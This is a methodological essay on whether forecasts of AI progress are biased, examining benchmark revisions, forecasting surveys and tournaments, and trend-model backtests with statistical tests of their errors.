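The survey's error on OSWorld was +12.6 points, or about 45 of the benchmark's 361 tasks. If the repairs turned 45 failures into successes for the best system, they account for the whole error. Running a single unchanged system on both versions is one way to check. XLANG Lab asks users to compare new results only with other new results, which is impossible for a forecast that started from an old result.

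On FrontierMath, the tester changed as well as the settings. The 24% start value that respondents saw after the o3 announcement came from OpenAI's own tests, while the organisers took the outcome of 40.7% from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's tests gave o3 lower scores than OpenAI's did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported a result of about 10% in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives 18.7% as its highest figure for the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gap may exist because OpenAI used better software around the model or more computing power, or because the two sets of problems differed (180 in OpenAI's, 290 in Epoch AI's).

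An inflated start value makes forecasts too high, which can be mistaken for a tendency to overestimate progress. People who answered after the announcement overshot by about 10 points. If they added the gain they expected to the inflated start value of 24% instead of 18.7%, that 5.3-point difference explains about half of their error.

Another change pushed the outcome up. On 13 November 2025, seven weeks before the forecast period ended, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each problem, because the models kept running out. The survey's nearly perfect forecast on FrontierMath may therefore be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

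The same could happen to forecasts for the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Anyone who forecast from the old scores now needs to know which version will be used to resolve the forecast. Similarly, the *OSWorld* project page now directs visitors to OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes as a separate and harder benchmark, with tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Resolving an old OSWorld forecast on the new benchmark by mistake would make the forecaster look far too optimistic.

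Incomplete testing can also distort the measured error of a forecast. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The maximum scores on the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average over five tasks is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The score also came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Leaving models untested can only lower the recorded best score. An error of +0.03 on this question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

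These problems alone could produce the survey's apparent bias. The errors on the four percentage-scale benchmarks averaged +6.6 points. That average falls to +0.9 if respondents would have forecast 10 points more on Cybench after seeing the correct start value of 45%, and if the whole OSWorld error came from repairs. Both assumptions are generous to the forecasters, but the data cannot rule them out.

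### Linking the old measure to the new one

When a benchmark changes, an analyst can convert between versions by using systems that have scores on both. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such scores when it revised its measure of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gives old and new values for seven models:

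| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A forecast of 138 minutes for GPT-5 would have been exactly right on the old version and 76 minutes too low on the new one. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

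In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the estimates still depend on the analyst's choices. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about 12 hours on all tasks but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR has kept private. A forecast of nine hours would be too low by the first figure and too high by the second. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks, and METR suspects the cause is the small number of tasks, not training on the public ones.

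Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used the seven models to test whether the new version only rescales the old one. Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same percentage, apart from noise. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At the estimated slope, fourfold growth in horizons on the old version corresponds to 5.3-fold growth on the new one, so a forecast that was exactly right on the old version would look too low on the new one.

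Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that with seven systems, the chance of detecting a departure from 1 reaches 80% only when the departure is about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems with both scores, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Collecting that many after the fact will be hard because developers withdraw old models, which is one reason METR retested only 14 of its original 33.

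The estimate also depends on two closely related models, the two versions of GPT-4. In METR's January figures the slope is 1.26 with them and 1.03 without them, with an interval for the lower figure from about 0.6 to 1.5. (Costa's slope is a little lower than 1.26, probably because he used values from after the March correction.) Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but he never removed both versions of GPT-4 together. The new task set may stretch the scale throughout, or it may just be harder for models from 2023.

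Costa also counted the sources of evidence on AI progress and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative records in his audit came from METR's time-horizon programme. He squared each source's share of the records, added the squares and took the inverse. The result was 1.85, meaning that the records are as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had supplied equal numbers. This would be the effective number of cases only if all records from one source shared exactly the same error and different sources shared none. Still, most of the records depend on one organisation's tasks and methods, so a quirk in those could affect most of the evidence at once.

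The audit is a single-author preprint, and its 62 AI systems are a hand-picked sample. Costa chose them partly to relate computing power to capability, so METR's share might be quite different in another sample. He used only public evidence and treated the old horizons as error-free in his regression. Noise in those values would by itself lower the slope.

### Checks to run before a test of bias

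1. List every question that the organisers asked, including cancelled and unresolved ones, and record why each missing outcome is missing. Run the test with the missing outcomes set to each extreme.
2. Fix the scoring date before looking at the outcomes. Score every "when" question, and every question with a later deadline, on the probability of the event by that date.
3. Find out whether anyone chose the questions, the benchmarks or the forecasters after seeing results. If so, leave those cases out of the test, however memorable they are.
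4. For both the start value and the outcome, write down the benchmark version, the organisation that ran the test, the software around the model and the computing budget. Costa asks forecasters to publish the same details with the forecast itself.
5. Where these details differ, look for systems with scores under both sets of conditions and use them to convert. If there are too few, calculate the error under each defensible measure and report the range. An error that changes sign within that range should not count as evidence for either direction.
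6. Group the outcomes by the organisation that measured them, and repeat the test without the largest group.

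## What surveys and tournaments show

Researchers have compared at least eight rounds of AI forecasts with outcomes. The rounds from before 2025 concern systems far weaker than today's, but any test for a lasting bias needs them because there are so few rounds. In most rounds, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks. On other measures of AI progress, they sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little.

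### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried.

Levermore (2023) scored the answers six and a half years later. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He scored every task on the same date, including those not yet achieved, so he avoided the false bias that comes from counting only early successes.

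Levermore's estimates add up to 9.35 expected events, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if the tasks are independent. Ten events is therefore very close to what we'd expect if the forecasters were calibrated. But the count of ten is uncertain, because it's hard to judge whether a laboratory could have done something it never tried. Levermore's 90% interval for the number achieved is 7 to 15, which runs from about one standard deviation below the forecast to about two and a half above it.

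He also tested whether different timing would have improved the forecasts. The original answers had a Brier score of 0.21. Making every date 1.2 times later raised it to 0.25, and making every date 1.2 times earlier raised it to 0.24. This suggests the timing was about right, but the differences are small. Over 32 tasks, a gap of 0.03 adds up to about 1, which is the penalty for being certain and wrong on one task.

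Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90% before scoring them. The rounded forecasts imply only 6.8 events, so anyone testing them for bias would find an underestimate that the rounding created.

The wording of the questions also affects the forecasts. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of 10 years, but those asked how likely it was within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the answers to questions that asked for a date. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and the same forecasts for three. The 2016 researchers might therefore have looked somewhat more pessimistic about AI progress if AI Impacts had asked only for probabilities.

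### Benchmarks and other measures in the Metaculus tournament

The Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of AI papers, and economic indicators such as share prices. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used PIT values to test the forecasts on the 69 resolved questions for bias. Taken together, the values were consistent with unbiased forecasts.

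Separating the categories changed the result. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain. The data that Prieto published for each question give these averages, where 0.5 is ideal and higher values mean faster progress than forecast:

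| Category | Questions | Average PIT value |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 0.24 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 0.23 |

The 32 benchmark questions amount to fewer than 32 independent cases, because many ask about the same benchmark on two or three dates. A t-test of whether their average differs from 0.5 gives a P value of 0.03 if all 32 are treated as independent, but 0.15 if the questions are first averaged within each of the 13 benchmarks. The hardware questions have the same problem. Two of the worst misses were on graphics card performance per dollar, and a single surge in card prices after the pandemic caused both.

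The underestimates also came mainly from the shorter-term forecasts. The average PIT value was 0.77 for benchmark questions due in June 2021, 0.65 for those due in January 2022 and 0.47 for those due in February 2023, so the two-year forecasts were about right on average. All the questions had closed to forecasts by spring 2021, so forecasters cannot have improved by learning from the early results. In several cases, they had seen no new record for a while and expected almost no change over the next few months, but then a new paper beat the old score.

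Prieto doubts that the other categories can support the conclusion that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests but surprisingly slowly in the real world. The supercomputers in the hardware questions mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

The forecasts did only a little better than a uniform distribution over the possible answers. On a log score where that baseline gets zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A mix of leading Metaculus users and AI safety experts did better in an earlier, more private Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, and Prieto found no bias in their forecasts on those or on 23 yes-or-no questions.

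Metaculus also scored 64 yes-or-no AI questions from across its whole platform. The community's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus researchers then simulated a community whose probabilities were exactly right, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that questions resolve independently. These results are reassuring about accuracy, but neither comparison tests whether the errors lean in one direction.

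### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform that pays prizes. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most closely watched benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.

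The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was about 7%, and forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's results were in the far right tail of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's software may have contributed, because it limited the width of some distributions. One participant thought this limit could have changed the verdict on the MMLU forecast but almost certainly not on MATH.

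The same forecasters overestimated progress on robustness, which is how well an image classifier classifies pictures altered to fool it. So they did not underestimate progress in every area of AI.

In July 2022, just after the surprise, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. This time the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that both he and the Metaculus community were well calibrated. According to a reader's comment on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the median MMLU forecast for 2023 was 83%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

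This looks like learning, but two benchmarks in one year are too few to establish it. The new forecasts were also made only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting two years ahead. Steinhardt scored his own forecasts, and the contest's published rules made him the judge of ambiguous cases.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It had four stages of discussion over four months, designed to reward accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

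Among the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, four concerned AI performance on tests. Three asked about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

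| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and superforecasters expected less than experts on every question.

The same people expected too much from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology can't explain the AI errors. Experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.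 Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising, a no-change forecast would have missed by even more than the participants did.

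### Why the four probabilities are not P values

The 2.3% and the 7.2% are the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcomes alone, and such a probability can be small even when the forecast is perfect. If a calibrated forecaster divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges, for example, the outcome will always fall in a range that was given a 10% probability. A P value covers every result at least as extreme as the actual one, so these figures don't show that the forecasts fail a test at the 5% or 10% level.

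The numbers are closer to P values if they are probabilities of scores at least as high as the actual ones. For one person's forecast, this probability is one minus the PIT value, and it should average 50% over many independent questions. But each published number summarises different distributions from dozens of people, so it does not test any one person's forecast.

The Olympiad question is also subject to censoring, because it asked for a date. Superforecasters thought a medal by July 2025 very unlikely, so the question could be among the 38 only if the result greatly surprised them. The tournament also asked when an AI-written book would become a *New York Times* bestseller, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. An overly optimistic forecast of a date can stay out of the record for years.

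Multiplying the four probabilities is even more misleading. For superforecasters, the product is about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes only if they were independent. Suppose a breakthrough with a 10% chance of happening would produce all four outcomes, and none can happen without it. Then each outcome has a 10% probability, and so do all four together, but multiplying would give 1 in 10,000. A single advance in mathematical reasoning could have led to both the higher MATH score and the Olympiad medal.

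The product of several P values is not a P value, even when the questions are independent, because multiplying by more numbers below 1 always makes the result smaller. Fisher's method corrects for this by comparing the product with the products expected by chance. When nobody knows how the P values are related, an analyst can use twice their average, which is valid under any dependence. In the table, the published probabilities are treated as P values to show how much the result depends on the method.

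| Method | Assumption | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Not a valid test | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| Fisher's method | Independent questions | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Twice the average | None about dependence | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The method in the last row is conservative because it allows for the worst possible dependence. The correct p-value for superforecasters is probably between 0.008 and 0.19, before adjusting for the selection of the Olympiad question. For experts, no valid method gives a significant result.

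### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The newest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in mid-2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The same people answer repeatedly, so LEAP will eventually show whether they correct their errors.

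LEAP's clearest miss so far is on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

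That score is imprecise because the test was small. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and testing more models makes it more likely that one will do so by luck. But forecasters were predicting the best recorded score, so they should have allowed for lucky runs. Todd, who is on the panel, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. If that means eight problems out of 15, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

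In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, using tasks that a model completes 80% of the time rather than half the time. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The table adds results that Todd collected in October 2026.

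| Question | Forecast | Latest result | Forecast too low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Yes |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Most below Todd's 32% | 40% at end of 2025; 94% in September 2026 | Yes |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 | Yes for the public; otherwise unsettled in May |
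| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn in July 2026 | Yes, unless revenue falls |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most about 4% | 5.7% | Yes |

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so the 94% may not be comparable with the original forecasts. The direction of the error does not depend on the 94%, because the score had already passed 32% by the end of 2025.

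The list is also one-sided because most of its questions were scored early. Of the five, only the one about work tasks had passed its deadline when Todd wrote. A best score can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time but cannot prove too high until the year is over. Early scoring therefore finds underestimates first. Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of LEAP by December 2026, and Todd's selection comes from one panellist's review of his own record.

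His best-known example comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it. If it is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. The example needs the same caution, however, because people remember large misses more easily than accurate forecasts, so the misses they cite are not a fair sample.

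Another LEAP forecast shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. That isn't yet a forecast proved two years too slow, because finding no significant difference does not show that the models are ahead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the panel's answers. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

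### The tally by round

The table lists these rounds alongside the AI Digest survey of 2025. A plus means outcomes on tests and tasks exceeded the forecasts, and a zero means no clear direction.

| Round | Forecasts made | Outcomes scored | Tests and tasks | Direction | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' survey | 2016 | 2023 | 32 tasks: 10 happened, about 9 expected | + (barely) | None scored |
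| Private Metaculus series | 2019–20 | By 2023 | 34 questions of all kinds | 0 | Included at left |
| Metaculus tournament | 2020–21 | 2021–23 | 32 benchmark questions | + | Progress overestimated |
| Hypermind contest | 2021 | 2022 | MATH and MMLU | + | Robustness overestimated |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts | 2022 | 2023 | MATH and MMLU | 0 | None |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | By mid-2025 | Four AI outcomes | + | Climate technology overestimated |
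| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | End of 2025 | Five benchmarks | + (small) | Revenue underestimated |
| LEAP | 2025–26 | Up to October 2026 | Two benchmarks already settled | + | Revenue and use at work underestimated |

Six rounds have a plus and none has a minus. A sign test on six out of six gives a two-sided P value of 0.031, which is just significant. But small and reasonable changes to the count remove the significance:

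| How the rounds are counted | Result | Two-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with a direction | 6 of 6 | 0.031 |
| 2016 survey treated as a tie | 5 of 5 | 0.063 |
| Metaculus tournament scored on all its questions | 5 of 6 | 0.22 |
| Only rounds whose periods do not overlap | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |

The last row is the most defensible because a sign test needs independent cases. The Hypermind contest covers mid-2021 to mid-2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers late 2022 to mid-2025, and the later LEAP waves cover the period since November 2025. Every other round overlaps at least one of these periods. MATH and MMLU also appear in three of the eight rounds. With only three independent periods, even three matching signs would not be statistically significant.

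A sign test also discards the two rounds with no direction, although they are evidence against a large and constant bias. It gives the AI Digest survey the same weight as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even though the survey's benchmark forecasts were much better. Epoch AI describes those forecasts as mostly "on the money", and only the ones for Cybench and OSWorld were clearly too low. Incorrect start values and repairs to a benchmark could account for most of the survey's average error, so an analyst could reasonably score this round as having no direction too.

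### A lasting bias or a few surprises

One reading of this record is that forecasters habitually underestimate progress on benchmarks. The pattern holds for crowds offered prize money, superforecasters and AI experts, but it does not extend to climate technology or to Metaculus' questions on hardware and papers. It also persisted after evidence that earlier forecasts had been too low. By November 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and the Forecasting Research Institute had published its finding that people had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The median LEAP expert still forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score less than half of what GPT-5.2 reached within weeks.

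The METR forecasts also fit this reading. The panel expected growth in the time horizon to slow markedly. An increase from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, while METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

Alternatively, two surprises may account for most of the misses, with forecasters adjusting after each one. The first was the jump in MATH scores in 2022, and the second was the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. If an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to be surprised in either direction, two surprises will both be upward one time in four. After the MATH surprise, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts for 2023 were well calibrated. Respondents to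 the AI Digest survey who answered after o3's results in December 2024 gave much higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those who answered earlier. Todd says his own forecasts improved once he stopped expecting a return to the slower pre-2024 trend.

LEAP members have changed their minds too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task also moved earlier, by 13 years to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

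These revisions fit both readings. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, so a long run of revisions towards faster progress would suggest that they adjust too slowly. But most of the revisions come from the same few years and respond to the same news, so they aren't independent evidence of this.

A shared surprise cannot fully explain the difference between two sets of FrontierMath forecasts. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, forecasters knew more, yet most of the panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Unexpectedly fast progress would have affected both groups. The gap suggests that any bias is specific to particular groups of forecasters, and that AI Digest's respondents, who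 were unusually interested in AI, may not share the panel's. However, this is only one benchmark, and the AI Digest forecast may have been right partly because errors cancelled out.

Either reading applies more to benchmarks than to AI's usefulness, which Naam finds that forecasts have overestimated. After scoring the Metaculus tournament, Prieto was about 80% confident that its forecasters had underestimated benchmark results, but thought they had probably begun to correct for this. Metaculus responded by opening a question about the average PIT value of its next benchmark questions, so that people could forecast whether the error would continue.

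## What trend models and graded scenarios show

A trend model fits a curve to past results and extends it. Because the model follows a fixed rule, an analyst can work out what it would have predicted at any earlier date, which nobody can do with a panel of people. These backdated predictions only partly make up for the shortage of cases, because analysts must check them against the same few years of outcomes as the human forecasts.

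### Backtesting six methods on 38 models

A backtest fits a forecasting method to older data and scores it on later data that the analyst already has. An expanding-window backtest does this several times, adding each scored period to the fitting data before fitting again.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a backtest to compare six ways of predicting the best scores on six benchmarks. They sorted 38 language models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and finally on the first three to predict the newest. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten.

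Every method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two of the six go straight from there to a benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict the model's general ability with a straight line and then convert that into a score. For general ability they use either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. These are the typical errors (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1:

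| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training computing power | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

The best method therefore missed by about 8 percentage points and the second-best by 9.5. Neither figure measures bias, because squaring the errors removes their signs.

Three test groups and six benchmarks give up to 18 combinations, but these are far from 18 independent cases. All three curves are fitted partly to the oldest group of models, so anything odd about that group affects every prediction. The benchmarks are also correlated. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single component explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores. The release dates they list place all three test groups between January and September 2024, so the backtest covers less than one year of progress, all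 within the period of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Picking the best of six methods also makes the winner look more accurate than it is. Suppose all six had the same true error of 0.10, that chance moved each measured error by about 0.02, and that these chance effects had a correlation of 0.5 because the methods share data. The lowest of the six measured errors would then be 0.082 on average, which matches the actual winner's error, even though no method was better than the others. The real methods probably do differ, but the table shows signs of noise, since Elo gave the second-best result with release dates and the worst with computing power.

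The cure is to score the chosen method on a period that played no part in the choice, and 2025 supplied one.

### The model's forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo for their real forecasts. PC-1 had done slightly better, but it needs scores on many benchmarks, which developers of frontier models do not always publish. The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the best out of a model with better prompts, tools and surrounding software.

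| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Outcome at end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | +0.40 |

The errors for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are based on the high-elicitation forecasts because the outcomes are the best published scores. Their root mean square is 12.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Somewhat larger errors are to be expected because these forecasts were made almost a year ahead, while some of the backtest's windows were only two months long.

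The RE-Bench error of +0.40 is hard to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues had no high-elicitation data for the benchmark and warned that their forecast might be too conservative for that reason. Elicitation can change scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple software and 62% with the best public version. The error could therefore reflect faster progress than forecast, more effort by the testers, or both. The outcome also covers only five of the seven tasks.

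They also forecast when the RE-Bench score would reach 1, the level of a human expert. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score passed 1 by the end of 2025, which was within the interval, but the interval was easy to hit because it spanned nearly eight years.

Pimpale and colleagues warned in advance that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models. Their forecast for Cybench was too low, but their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was not.

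The AI Digest survey's respondents made the same two mistakes as the formula, overshooting SWE-bench Verified by 7.1 points and undershooting Cybench by 20. Although the formula and the respondents produced their forecasts differently, their similar errors are not independent confirmation of bias, because both Cybench errors are measured against the same score, 82%. If that score had been 64%, both errors would have nearly disappeared.

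The extra forecaster adds little to the effective number of cases. If outcomes surprise everyone by about 12 points and each forecaster's own judgement adds 3 points of independent error, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 144/(144 + 9), or 0.94. The formula then gives 1.03 effective cases for two forecasters of one outcome. The forecasters' judgements may also not have been independent. The survey gave respondents an outdated best score of 35% on Cybench, and the highest score in Pimpale and colleagues' tests was 20%, with no result for o1.

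Agreement between forecasters shows only that the error was not one group's private blunder.

### METR's trend as a forecast

METR's time horizons have a longer history than most benchmarks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% time horizon for frontier models released since 2019. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. As a forecast, the trend is:

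future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / 207)

The 207-day figure comes from a revised fit that includes o3, which came out after the first version of the paper, so o3 is not a completely fair test. Including it makes little difference, since *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes the earlier figure as 212 days.

Growth over the following nine months was faster than the trend, which implies a 2.5-fold increase. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, put the actual increase at about sixfold.

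The table projects the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to four later models, once using the horizons METR (2026) reported on its old set of tasks and once using those on its new set. Horizons are in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Days later | Old tasks: projected | Old tasks: measured | New tasks: projected | New tasks: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
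| o3 | 51 | 66 | 94 (48–165) | 71 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 75 | 86 (44–144) | 80 | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 97 | 138 (68–281) | 104 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 140 | 289 (110–1,268) | 150 | 320 (170–729) |

All eight measured horizons are above their projections. On the old tasks, every projection lies within the measured interval, but on the new tasks, three of the four fall below it. An analyst could therefore report either "consistent with the trend" or "faster than the trend" by choosing which set of tasks to use.

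Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks. If Costa is right that growth is 1.206 times as fast on the new tasks, a doubling time of 207 days on the old tasks corresponds to about 172 days on the new ones. The projections then rise to 74 minutes for o3, 116 for GPT-5 and 181 for Claude Opus 4.5. The first two are almost exactly at the bottom of their intervals, and the third is inside its interval. METR's March 2026 correction narrows the gap further, but even the largest cut, 20%, would leave Claude Opus 4.5's measured value at 256 minutes, still above the projected 181.

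The intervals are also poorly suited to this comparison. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that they are too wide to reveal the trend over short periods, and points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially although the later model is obviously better. That is a fair objection to reading single points off the chart, but Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Dividing one model's horizon by another's cancels much of this shared error, so growth is more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

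### Why successive models are nearly one case

Three of the four models set a new record when they came out (Claude Opus 4 was below o3). Their errors, in doublings on the new tasks, are +0.77 for o3, +1.04 for GPT-5 and +1.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. A t-test that treats these three errors as independent gives a P value of 0.01, which looks like good evidence that the trend is biased.

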